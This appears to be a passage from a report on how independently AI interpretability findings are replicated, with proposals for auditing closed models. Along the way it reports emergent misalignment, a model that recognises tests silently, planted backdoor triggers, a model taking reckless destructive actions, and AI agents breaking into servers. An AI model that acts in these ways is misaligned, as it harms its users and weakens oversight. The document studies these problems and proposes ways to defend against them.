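DeepMind has released SAEs for its Gemma models, so outside researchers can examine the same features in the same models as the company. Vetter and colleagues did this with Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The feature that gave 62% misaligned answers is number 16410 in a public dictionary, and anyone with enough computer memory can repeat the steering. Nobody outside OpenAI can do that with feature 10 in GPT-4o. However, Vetter and colleagues used DeepMind's dictionaries to test OpenAI's finding, so their results do not confirm or contradict anything DeepMind reported about Gemma.

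In 2025, Soligo, DeepMind's Nanda and two colleagues reported that another company's open-weight models, when fine-tuned on different harmful datasets, share nearly the same misalignment direction, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. They also published their misaligned versions of Qwen2.5 14B, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. In a more direct check, Nadaf used those same models and found a shared direction with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for a baseline.

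Li and colleagues found limits to this agreement. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions for medical and financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code had −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model raised the rate to 15.3%. A company that used one ready-made direction to remove misalignment could therefore make its model more misaligned. Rewriting the medical advice as code also made the directions less alike, so the format of the training data matters as well as its content.

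### How much outsiders checked on closed and open models

Open weights let outsiders find specific mistakes. Huang and colleagues showed within about four months that particular explanations of GPT-2's neurons were wrong, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could count how many weights in OpenAI's sparse model have a reliable explanation. Outsiders have confirmed the general idea of the GPT-4o result in several other models, but without GPT-4o's weights they cannot check whether feature 10 means what OpenAI says or separates good models from bad ones as cleanly as reported.

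| Claim | Original model | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's best explanations predict when neurons are active | GPT-2 XL (open) | Reproduced in part | On the same neurons, they scored 0.56 out of 1, far above chance but with many errors |
| Weight-sparse models have smaller circuits | Small OpenAI models (open) | Reproduced in part | Drori found this clearly on two of three tasks |
| Their circuits show how the full model works | Small OpenAI models (open) | Not recovered | Drori's circuits often worked differently from the full model, but Drori pruned in a different way |
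| Persona features control emergent misalignment | GPT-4o (closed) | Reproduced | Steering with such features worked in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models |
| Restoring assistant features reduces misalignment | GPT-4o (closed) | Reproduced | Vetter and colleagues found this in open models |
| Feature 10 separates misaligned from aligned versions | GPT-4o (closed) | Untested | Outsiders cannot read GPT-4o's activations |
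| Different harmful datasets produce the same misalignment direction | Qwen2.5 14B (open) | Reproduced in part | It held for datasets of bad advice but not for insecure code |
| "Correct letter" heads choose the answer | Chinchilla 70B (closed) | Untested | Outsiders do not have the model |

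## Judging how independent a replication is

Drori rebuilt OpenAI's weight-sparse models, and Arditi and Chen found persona features in open-weight models. All three did this work in Anthropic's fellowship programme. None of them worked for the laboratory whose claim they tested, but all had a tie to one of its main competitors. A replicator described as an outsider may therefore still have ties to a competing laboratory.

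A tie to the original team can affect a replication even when everyone is honest. Someone who learned the methods from that team will probably share its views about which controls matter. Someone who hopes to work there may keep looking for bugs after a failed replication but stop after a successful one. *Replications in Psychology Research* (Makel, Plucker and Hegarty, 2012) found that about 92% of replications in psychology succeeded when they shared an author with the original study, compared with about 65% when they did not. Part of that gap may be due to skill, because the original researchers know how to run their own experiment.

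### A procedure for grading independence

A reader can start with seven questions about the replicators and the laboratory whose claim they tested:

1. Who employed them while they did the work?
2. Who paid for their time and computing?
3. Who supervised them?
4. Who supplied the models, tools, data or unpublished drafts?
5. Who chose the experiments?
6. Who could delay publication or remove parts of the text?
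7. Who gains if the replication succeeds, and who gains if it fails?

The answers to the first six determine the grade:

| Grade | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Internal | The laboratory's own staff did all the work |
| Joint | The laboratory's staff co-wrote the study, supervised it or chose its experiments, or the laboratory paid for it or could block publication |
| Linked | The replicators ran the study themselves, but the laboratory invited them, gave them unpublished material or has a stake in their organisation |
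| Separate | The replicators used only public material and had none of these ties |

If several grades apply, using the least independent one is safest, because a single supervisor can influence every decision in a study. Using a laboratory's published code does not lower the grade, but it is worth noting because a bug in the code would affect both the original and the replication.

The seventh question is better kept separate from the grade, because a replicator's interests can favor either outcome. A competitor may want a result to fail, or may want it to hold so that the competitor can use the method.

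A laboratory often has partial control over publication. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, began a four-month assessment inside OpenAI in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions, but it cannot publish what employees told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. These terms do not give OpenAI a veto, so a study under them would be linked, or joint if OpenAI also paid for it.

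### Finding the ties

The affiliations under a paper's title are not enough to establish that a replication is independent. Ties to the original laboratory may also appear in footnotes, acknowledgements, statements of who contributed what, or the laboratory's own announcements. Hanna and Ameisen, who looked for planning in Qwen3 models, list the University of Amsterdam for Hanna and Anthropic for Ameisen, and only a footnote adds that Hanna did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme. In its announcement of circuit-tracer, Anthropic names Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski as the fellows who developed the library, and Ameisen and Lindsey as their mentors. Ameisen and Lindsey are also the first two names on the paper that introduced the method the library implements.

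Two replications that might look unrelated, one on Gemma 2 2B and one on Qwen3, involve the same people. The Qwen3 study also used the circuit-tracer library and transcoders from the earlier project. Together, the two therefore provide less evidence than two independent tests would.

| Replication | Ties to the laboratory that made the claim | Grade | Other interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas and language circuits in Gemma 2 2B (circuit-tracer) | Two Anthropic fellows built the library, with mentors from the original team | Joint | A success also promotes the library |
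| Planning in Qwen3 (Hanna and Ameisen) | One author was an Anthropic fellow and the other an employee | Joint | Ameisen worked on the original study |
| Jacobian lens on Qwen 3.6 27B (Nanda, Blank and Bhatia) | Anthropic invited Nanda to comment and shared a draft | Linked | Nanda works for a rival, Google DeepMind |
| Circuit tracing on GPT-2 Small (Goodfire) | Anthropic has invested in Goodfire | Linked | Goodfire sells interpretability tools |
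| Persona features in Llama and Qwen (Arditi and Chen) | None known to OpenAI, which made the claim | Separate | The authors were fellows at a rival, Anthropic |
| Concept injection in Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen3-235B (Lederman and Mahowald) | University researchers | Separate, unless a laboratory funded them | A surprising result can help an academic career |
| Concept injection in Llama 3.1 405B, and the lens on GPT-2 | Individuals working on their own | Separate, if they have no undisclosed ties | Attention, or a future job at a laboratory |

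The last two grades are provisional because an author with a university address may still have a grant from the laboratory, free computing from it, or a previous job there. If the author is anonymous, a reader may be unable to check for any of these ties.

Nanda's case is the hardest to grade. Anthropic introduces his contribution to the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues as including an independent replication. He and two researchers he mentored ran their own experiments and reported failures. But Anthropic chose its commentators and published their reviews, and Nanda had previously worked there. He also writes that he already suspected models have a working memory, so he needed less evidence than a sceptic would. His employer has no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic, though he hopes to use the lens to audit Google's Gemini models.

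### How much a tie should change the verdict

The independence grade does not measure quality. The person who tested the lens on GPT-2 had no tie to Anthropic but was a self-described beginner. Jacopin had to search for the steering strengths that Anthropic left out of its paper, whereas a replicator in contact with the original team could have asked for them. Ideally, a claim has support from people who know the method well and from people with no stake in it.

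A tie also affects successes and failures differently. Suppose a separate team reports a success 80% of the time if a claim holds for the model it tests, and 10% of the time if it does not. A success then multiplies the odds that the claim holds by

$$\frac{0.8}{0.1} = 8$$

Suppose a team with close ties reports a success 90% of the time if the claim holds and 30% of the time if it does not. Its success multiplies the odds that the claim holds by only 3. A reader who initially thought the claim was 50% likely to hold would raise that to 75% after this team's success, compared with 89% after the separate team's.

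A failed replication, by contrast, is stronger evidence when it comes from the team with close ties. A failure reported by the separate team multiplies the odds by $0.2/0.9 \approx 0.22$, which lowers the reader's confidence from 50% to 18%. A failure reported by the team with close ties multiplies them by $0.1/0.7 \approx 0.14$, which lowers it to about 12%. The percentages are invented, but the principle applies to the Qwen3 study. Its finding that models seldom plan a whole line of poetry deserves some extra weight because an Anthropic researcher who had worked on the original research co-wrote the study.

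### The laboratory's conflict of interest

A laboratory has a conflict of interest when it stands to gain from a particular answer to a question it is supposed to settle on the evidence. This doesn't mean it has distorted anything. In interpretability, the concern is that the laboratory has several kinds of control at once. It owns the model, so it decides who can test a claim. It also chooses the examples, often publishes them on its own website without outside referees, and then cites its findings when it assesses whether the model is safe to release. None of these steps requires agreement from anyone without a stake in the outcome.

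In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports using interpretability methods to look for signs that the model suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. It found them in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural tests. Anthropic considered this low enough, together with other evidence, to remain confident in its picture of the model's behaviour, though it acknowledged that the suspicion could make such tests less reliable. In the same system card, Anthropic says the model's capabilities had increased so much that the company decided to give it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity instead of releasing it generally.

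Outsiders could not check the 29%. They could debate whether it is low, but the company that made that judgement was also deploying the model. The question is no less important for later models. On the audit measure that gave 43% for Mythos 5.2, cheema lists 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. These figures come from a different scoring method than the 29%, so they do not show a rise from it.

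Medicine has much better data on how funding affects results. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) compared studies of drugs and medical devices by who paid for them. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27% more likely to report favourable results on effectiveness and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. Standard checks for bias in a study's design did not explain the difference. A sponsor can affect the result before a trial begins, for example by choosing a weak treatment for comparison.

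The equivalent in interpretability would be a well-run experiment on unusually favourable prompts or features. The percentages from medicine don't apply to interpretability, since no regulator requires trials of its findings and most of them aren't products. The problem is worse in interpretability in one respect, because an outside team can buy an approved drug and run a new trial but can't buy access to Claude's activations.

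### What can be said for the laboratories

Laboratories publish some findings that make them look worse. In the summary of its alignment assessment for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware these actions are transgressive. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the alignment risk from very low to low. Google DeepMind's team published its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, a method it had invested heavily in.

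Some of these studies also test the laboratory's own reassuring results. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic describes suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested and then repeating scenarios designed to tempt it into misbehaving. In one comparison, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to 8%. Anthropic's decision to keep testing after a result of 0% suggests that it wanted more than a good score.

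Such admissions are more credible than favourable findings because, like a friendly team's failure to replicate a result, they go against the interests of the people reporting them. But they don't show what a laboratory left out, and a company may gain trust by disclosing a moderate problem.

A finding that outsiders have not checked remains unconfirmed, even if only the laboratories can study the largest models. Their exclusive access is a good argument for publishing the findings anyway, because everyone would know less if they stopped, and for giving outsiders better access.

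Critics have interests too. An academic may get more attention for overturning a famous result than for confirming it, and an interpretability company needs customers. Goodfire, which published Cammarata's argument that individual neurons are mostly understandable, has unusually complicated interests. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* describes it as Anthropic-backed and reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was involved in its talks with OpenAI. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

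Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down. In November 2026 it instead agreed to send researchers into OpenAI to analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own staff. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Goodfire has one leading laboratory as an investor and another as a partner, and its research challenges a method that the investor made popular. A reader could imagine a motive for almost any result it publishes, so the outside measurements on 23 models are a better guide to its sparsity claims than speculation about motives.

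### What employees can tell outsiders

A replicator often needs an employee to supply a missing detail, and the company decides what its employees may say. Disagreements about this can become serious, as a dispute at OpenAI shows. In early October 2026, news organisations reported that the company had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

OpenAI fired the three researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator.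 OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate how OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. In their letter, the researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company might reasonably want to protect. It also quotes Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, as saying that California protects employees who report problems internally or to the government, but not those who report them to private organisations.

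The three researchers feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety. The dispute did not concern an interpretability finding, but if the researchers are right, employees may also hesitate to tell a replicator that a published result is fragile or that a colleague failed to repeat it.

### Why a count of replications can mislead

The success rate of replications depends on whether one counts studies or experiments. In the summary of his commentary, Nanda writes that his team replicated the core claims about the Jacobian lens on Qwen 3.6 27B, which would count as one successful study out of one. Of the nine experiments in that study, six gave at least a partly positive result, one was ambiguous and two failed.

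Replicators also tend to begin with famous examples, such as the Dallas prompt, and with methods that are easy to try, so the results they test aren't a random sample. Nanda's team found that a coding agent could reproduce the lens fairly well from the paper alone. In a quick trial on a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, fitting a lens on four prompts took about an hour on eight H200 chips. Natural language autoencoders need far more computing power, so fewer people are likely to train their own.

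What laboratories release influences which claims outsiders test. Anthropic's first demonstrations of circuit-tracer covered multi-step reasoning and multilingual representations, so an outsider who begins with those examples is using the tool where it is already known to work. Claims that only the laboratory can test, such as the 29% for Mythos Preview, are left out of the count of replications.

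Publication then filters the results again. Let $s$ be the share of attempts that succeed, $a$ the chance that someone writes up a success where others can find it, and $b$ the same chance for a failure. The share of successes in the visible record is

$$\frac{s\,a}{s\,a + (1-s)\,b}$$

Suppose 20 of 40 replication attempts succeed, and replicators write up 90% of the successes but only 30% of the failures. A reader would find 18 successes and 6 failures, a success rate of 75% instead of 50%.

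The filter can favor failures when a claim is famous, because a failure may attract more attention than another success once several teams have confirmed the claim. Some null results become full papers, as Jacopin's did, but many others remain in forum posts or code repositories, where a search of the academic literature will miss them. The 400 failed trials on Llama 3.1 405B and the poor results on GPT-2 came from individuals, who have less reason than academics to turn a null result into a paper.

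A reader can better judge how well a finding holds up by searching forums and repositories as well as papers, grouping replications that share authors, tools or dictionaries, and looking for preregistered studies that reported every outcome. Five experiments reported this way, two of them failures, may be more informative than five separate successes, because the reader knows how many attempts there were.

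## Arrangements that would let outsiders verify claims about closed models

A figure such as the 29% for Claude Mythos Preview depends on activations that only Anthropic can read, so replications on open-weight models cannot check it. A laboratory could make such claims easier to check in several ways. The simplest require only better records, while the most demanding let outsiders test the closed model itself.

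### Release packages

A release package contains what an outsider needs to repeat an analysis on another model. For a steering result, that means the code, the exact prompts, the layer, the identifier of each feature, the steering strength with its unit, the success rate without steering, and the model's unedited answers. Because Anthropic did not report the strengths used in its rhyme experiment, Jacopin needed eight times as many measurements. Jacopin's own paper lists commands, running times and feature identifiers. It also reports that Jacopin's transcoder code matched circuit-tracer to about one part in a million on all 90 features compared, so a coding error in that step is unlikely to explain the null results.

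Laboratories already release parts of such packages. The Hugging Face page for one natural language autoencoder (NLA), *nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av*, lists the exact base model and an Apache licence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the instructions for the model that grades NLA descriptions for signs of test awareness. They could also publish the descriptions and grades behind each figure for Claude without releasing its weights, though publishing the transcripts as well could spoil the tests for future models.

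In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI agents could reproduce a paper's result from the materials released with it. They gave four agents 100 papers from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS and specified one result from each to reproduce. The highest success rate of any agent was 41% for papers that came with code, data and weights, 27% for those without weights, and 15% for those without code. Each group contains different papers, so part of the gap may be due to differences in difficulty.

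Released code often fails too. *The Story is Not the Science* examined 30 interpretability projects, some by people and some by AI agents, and found at least one reproducibility failure in over 90% of them, often caused by missing packages or mismatched array shapes. It makes sense for someone outside the team to run the code on a clean machine before publication. Even if the code runs perfectly, outsiders have to trust the laboratory's numbers from the closed model.

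### Parallel results and registered predictions

Outsiders would have to take less on trust if a laboratory also ran each experiment on an open-weight model and published both sets of results. They could then repeat the open-model experiments exactly. If their results matched, they would know that the code and reporting are sound, and would only have to trust that the laboratory ran the same experiments on the closed model. Anthropic has released NLAs for open-weight models, but the test-awareness experiments in its NLA paper all use Claude Opus 4.6. Repeating them on Llama 3.3 70B would give outsiders results they could check.

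Registered predictions make it harder for a laboratory to choose favourable examples. An outsider writes the test prompts, and the laboratory publishes a dated prediction of what its tool will show before running it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar when they predicted that more realistic prompts would lower the rate of test awareness. The rate was equal or lower on all 11 evaluations, although several of the differences were within the noise. But Anthropic chose the evaluations and had Claude rewrite the prompts. Outsiders also cannot see whether a laboratory ran a test as described.

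Registration also does not prevent bad design. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, tested whether Claude can tell from a small network's weights what the network does, and fixed the grading rules before each experiment. In one experiment, Claude had to draw the shape that a small image generator produces. The scoring program always chose a circle, a square or a triangle, so it marked all 15 drawings as correct, although some showed digits. Kundu kept the rule and reported the problem.

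### Invited commentary and conference tracks

For its July 2026 paper on the Jacobian lens, Anthropic sent an advance draft to outside experts and published their reviews. Dehaene and colleagues italicise the passages about findings that came after their first draft, so readers can see what happened in response to their questions. The two neuroscientists thought that 25 active concepts was a lot for a working memory, since people can hold only three or four. In a further analysis, the active words formed only about six coherent ideas. Reviewers from Eleos AI Research, a non-profit that studies possible consciousness in AI, pointed out that the rest of the model may not consist of the separate specialised modules that global workspace theory assumes.

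Commentary of this kind can lead to new experiments on the closed model, but Anthropic controlled those experiments, and no editor could have refused publication. It would be better if a journal chose the reviewers and the laboratory had to run one experiment of each reviewer's choice and report the result, whatever it was.

Some conferences have tracks for reproducibility studies, where null results are welcome. Jacopin wrote for one where studies test whether a result holds on other models and whether a different measure would change the conclusion. Salunkhe and colleagues report that in the ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge, where AI agents tried to reproduce papers, the organisers told the judge model not to trust the agents' assessments of their own work. The organisers also rechecked every claim that a paper was wrong.

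Michaelov and colleagues know of only one conference rule about closed models, which tells reviewers of language research not to ask for closed models as baselines. A conference could require a release package and a parallel open-weight result from any paper on a closed model. This requirement would not cover findings that laboratories publish only on their own websites.

### AI agents that rerun papers

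Agents greatly reduce the work of checking. The agent in *The Story is Not the Science* found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers had identified, along with 51 that the reviewers had missed. It was also faster than the reviewers, who took an average of 2.2 hours per project. The agent's agreement with the reviewers fell from over 80% to about 45% when it could not run the code. The reviewers were three of the paper's authors, so an outside panel might have judged the extra 51 problems differently.

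An agent's failure to replicate a result is weak evidence against the paper. In Salunkhe and colleagues' study, failed runs used only 29% of their computing budget on average, and the most common mistake was implementing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. The study tested no Claude, GPT or Gemini models, so the best current agents would probably do better. Agents also have particular trouble with steering. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tested ten agent configurations on 20 tasks with sparse autoencoders. The agents came close to experts at distinguishing concepts but were well behind at changing a model's behaviour.

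In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra could read the weights of small neural networks as text, describe what the networks do, repair them and write new ones, which they called weight-space programming. A team at the Alan Turing Institute began a three-day replication the day after the MIT post appeared. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) report in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* that Astra's networks for the video game Breakout scored 514, 550 and 307, compared with 517 in the original study. Astra did equally well on a mirrored version of the game that exists nowhere else, so it was not recalling a network from its training data. On new games, it could identify where objects were on the board but mostly missed what the player's actions did.

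Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra wrote most of the code for this replication, and no independent reviewer has checked it. Both belong to the model families under test, so a blind spot they share could affect the experiment as well as the answers.

Kundu's study, which tested Claude, comprised 193 runs and cost $83.38. In its most direct comparison with the original, Claude edited a small open-weight model and raised its score on a mathematics test from 6.7% to 58.1%, whereas Astra had raised it from 7.9% to 48.1%. Astra had removed an internal direction that made the model repeat itself, while Claude changed the output layer. More than a quarter of Claude's gain came from making the edited model's word choice more random. A replicator who compared only the scores would have missed these differences in method.

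Both teams could work quickly because they needed only ordinary paid access to the closed models. An agent with the same access could not check a claim about Claude's activations.

### Hosted experiments on the closed model

A company could let outsiders submit prompts and analysis code, run them on its closed model, and return the results without releasing the weights. Researchers can already do this with open-weight models, but no such public service exists for Claude or GPT. Such a service would let a replicator repeat the Dallas experiment on the original model, with new prompts and with random directions as controls. The replicator would still have to trust that the company ran the right model and returned unaltered results.

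Returning everything would give away part of the model. Suppose that the final activations have $d$ numbers, and that a user collects $d$ independent activations as the columns of a matrix $H$ and the matching vocabulary scores as the columns of $S$. Since the scores are $S = W_U H$, the user can calculate

$$W_U = S H^{-1}$$

which is one of the model's weight matrices. A service could prevent this by returning only summaries, such as averages or the effect of a patch on one answer, and by limiting the number of requests.

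Kundu built something similar on a small scale. Claude worked in an isolated program and sent requests to a second program, which checked the remaining budget, ran the network and returned a summary. A laboratory could put an outside researcher in Claude's place.

### Inspectors, government institutes and private auditors

Inspectors working on a company's premises, with access to the weights, the laboratory's own tools and the training data, could rerun a published experiment exactly and then repeat it with different prompts. The public would have to trust their report, because the inspectors could not publish most of the evidence.

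Parts of such an arrangement already exist. Apollo Research is working inside OpenAI, but its task is to assess deceptive behaviour, not to rerun published interpretability results. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute test models before release, mostly by examining their behaviour. A government institute has no product to sell and can handle secret material, but it usually depends on companies to cooperate voluntarily. A private auditor can start sooner, though the company it audits may be paying for the work. Either could begin by choosing one published claim at random each year and rerunning the experiment behind it on the original model.

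### Models with a planted secret

Inspectors with full access to a model can still misinterpret its internal workings. A planted-secret test checks an interpretability tool against a known answer. One group trains a specific fact or goal into a copy of the model, and others use the tool to try to find it. The first group then checks their answers.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs in an audit where the secret came from invented documents about an Oxford paper on 52 biases in reward models. Further training taught Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit 47 of them.

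Anthropic changed the grading rules while developing this test because its researchers thought an earlier version gave too little credit for evidence from inside the model, which is the kind an NLA supplies. They added a clause to correct this, tuned the rules on 22 reports they had graded by hand, and froze them. The change may well be fair, but in an outside test, someone with no stake in the tool would set the rules before reading any reports. This matters because the evidence on such tools is mixed. Barez and colleagues report that activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about activations, have not clearly helped AI auditors.

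A planted-secret test should also require the auditor to describe the secret, because an auditor can identify the suspicious model without understanding what is wrong with it. Goworek and colleagues trained pairs of small language models, one of which wrote gibberish whenever it saw a trigger word. Astra, reading only the weights, identified the poisoned model in 10 of 10 runs when the poisoned data was mixed in throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when it came at the end. Guessing would get at least 7 right 17% of the time. Astra never found the trigger word or described the behaviour.

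A planted secret may also be easier to find than a natural one. In the reviews collected with Dehaene and colleagues' commentary, Nanda warns that this kind of training can make a model think about the planted topic all the time. Once a test is public, later models may have been trained on descriptions of it, so auditors need new secrets.

### Showing that the inspected model is the deployed one

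A company could show inspectors one model and sell another. A cryptographic commitment can rule out part of this. The company publishes

$$C = \text{hash}(w \,\Vert\, r)$$

where $w$ is the file of weights, $r$ is a secret random number, and the hash is a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single bit of the file. An inspector who receives $w$ and $r$ can recalculate $C$. If it matches, these are the weights that the company committed to.

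The match does not show that customers receive answers from those weights. To test that, the inspector could collect answers from the public service and check whether they are about as probable under the committed model as answers the inspector generates with it. The inspector could not expect an exact match, because the service chooses words at random and its hardware affects the arithmetic. Alternatively, a secure chip could sign each answer together with the hash of the weights it has loaded. The company would also have to commit to its system prompt and filters, since these can change the answers.

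A commitment would also be an easy way to assure researchers that the model version has not changed between two experiments, but it would not show whether a finding is true.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

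None of these laws gives researchers a right to test an interpretability finding, but they could affect such findings indirectly. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This might apply to a company that cited an interpretability tool's readings as evidence of safety while knowing they were unreliable. An Illinois auditor might have to examine such a tool if the company's safety framework relied on it. An honest mistake about a feature or a circuit would probably not break any of these laws.

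### Cost, trade secrets and captured auditors

Companies can object that inspections take staff and computing power away from other work, including safety work. That is a good reason not to inspect every finding, but the objection is much weaker for findings that a company uses to justify releasing a model. It is also much weaker for release packages, which mostly contain things the researchers already have.

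Leaks are a more serious problem. Inspectors would see the model's design, and a careless service could expose more than intended. Kundu's first version of the isolated program left a folder with another model's weights readable. Kundu noticed this while preparing a later experiment, and the logs showed that Claude had not looked at any files. A company with far more valuable secrets would want an independent security check before opening such a service. The company could also review reports for confidential details, as long as it could not remove a verdict. Steering strengths and baseline rates reveal very little about how to build a model, so protecting trade secrets is a poor excuse for withholding them.

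Auditors can become too close to the companies they inspect, especially if they need the next contract. Companies could instead pay into a common fund, and an outside body could assign auditors at random and guarantee that they keep their access after an unfavourable report. That body could also test the auditors by occasionally giving them a tool it knows is broken. Government inspectors don't need contracts, but they may face pressure from ministers who want the company's investment.

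### A verification plan for a tool that detects test awareness

Suppose a company claims that its tool flags 80% of the transcripts in which its closed model recognises that it is being tested but doesn't say so, and only 2% of other transcripts. Suppose also that a regulator would accept the tool if it clearly flags more than 70% of the first group and less than 5% of the second.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method is a useful model for such a tool. They sample 50 tokens from a transcript, have an NLA describe each activation, and flag the transcript if a grader finds test awareness in any description. Two authors agreed with the grader on 97% of 186 descriptions. But errors add up over 50 descriptions. If a share $q$ of them are false alarms, and these are independent, the share of transcripts wrongly flagged is

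$$1 - (1-q)^{50}$$

or 5% when $q$ is 0.1% and 39% when $q$ is 1%. A check of 186 descriptions cannot reliably tell these two rates apart. In ordinary use, the method flagged 2 of 50 coding transcripts, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. The detection rate is unknown, because nobody knows when Claude really recognised a test.

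The plan solves this with planted secrets. An auditor invents ten harmless cues, such as the names of fictitious suppliers. For each cue, the company trains one copy of the model on documents saying that conversations containing the cue are tests, and teaches it not to mention this unless asked. A control copy learns that the same cue refers to a branch office. The auditor then takes 600 different tasks from real conversations, with the users' permission, and divides them at random:

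- 200 go to the planted copies with the cue, and the tool should flag these.
- 200 go to the planted copies without the cue.
- 200 go to the control copies with the cue.

| Step | Who does it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | The company's tool team | Fixes the layer, grader and threshold, and publishes hashes of the tool and the model |
| Register | The auditor | Publishes the pass marks and gives the cues and labels to a government institute |
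| Plant | Company engineers outside the tool team | Train the 20 copies while an inspector watches |
| Check the planting | The inspector | Asks each copy, in a separate branch of the conversation, whether it was a test, and stops the trial if under 95% of the answers are right |
| Run | The inspector | Applies the frozen tool to all 600 transcripts in random order, without the labels |
| Score | The government institute | Matches the flags with the labels |
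| Publish | The auditor | Reports every result after the company has checked for trade secrets |

The tool passes if it flags at least 152 of the 200 transcripts with a planted test and at most 12 of the other 400. A tool that detects only 70% of planted tests would meet the first threshold about 4% of the time, and one with a 5% false-alarm rate would meet the second about 4% of the time. A tool as good as the company claims would meet the first threshold 93% of the time and the second 94%, so it would pass about 87% of the time.

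These calculations treat the transcripts as independent, but each cue appears in 20 of the 200 planted tests, and the tool may work better for some cues than for others. If results for the same cue have a correlation of 0.05, the 200 transcripts are worth only

$$\frac{200}{1 + 19 \times 0.05} \approx 103$$

independent ones. The auditor should therefore report the rate for each cue and treat a narrow pass as undecided. As a control, the inspector also runs the tool on activations swapped between transcripts at random. The planted tests should then draw no more flags than the others.

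A low detection rate could mean that the tool missed the model's awareness, or that the copy knew what the cue meant but didn't think of it during the task. The question in the separate branch cannot show which happened because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, asking lets a model draw conclusions it had not drawn before.

Planted awareness may be unusually easy to detect, so the inspector's last test runs the tool on the unmodified model, using 100 pairs of tasks. Each pair has an artificial and a realistic version of the same task. Nobody knows the right answers for this model, but the tool should flag the artificial version more often. If the two versions get different verdicts in 25 pairs, the tool must have flagged the artificial version in at least 18 of them.

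Running the tool in the main trial would cost up to $300 at $20 per million tokens, the price that Kundu lists for output from Claude Opus 5.5. The trial generates up to 15 million tokens, with 50 descriptions per transcript and at most 500 tokens per description. Training the 20 copies and paying the staff would cost far more.

If the tool passes, readers can use its error rates to interpret later results. Let $s$ be the detection rate, $f$ the false-alarm rate and $r$ the share of transcripts that the tool flags in a new evaluation. The share in which the model silently recognised the test is then roughly

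$$\frac{r - f}{s - f}$$

With $s = 80\%$ and $f = 3\%$, a flag rate of 4% means that the model recognised the test in about 1% of transcripts, and a flag rate of 40% means that it did so in about 48%. The correction assumes that the tool works as well on natural awareness as on planted awareness, and the trial can support that assumption only indirectly.
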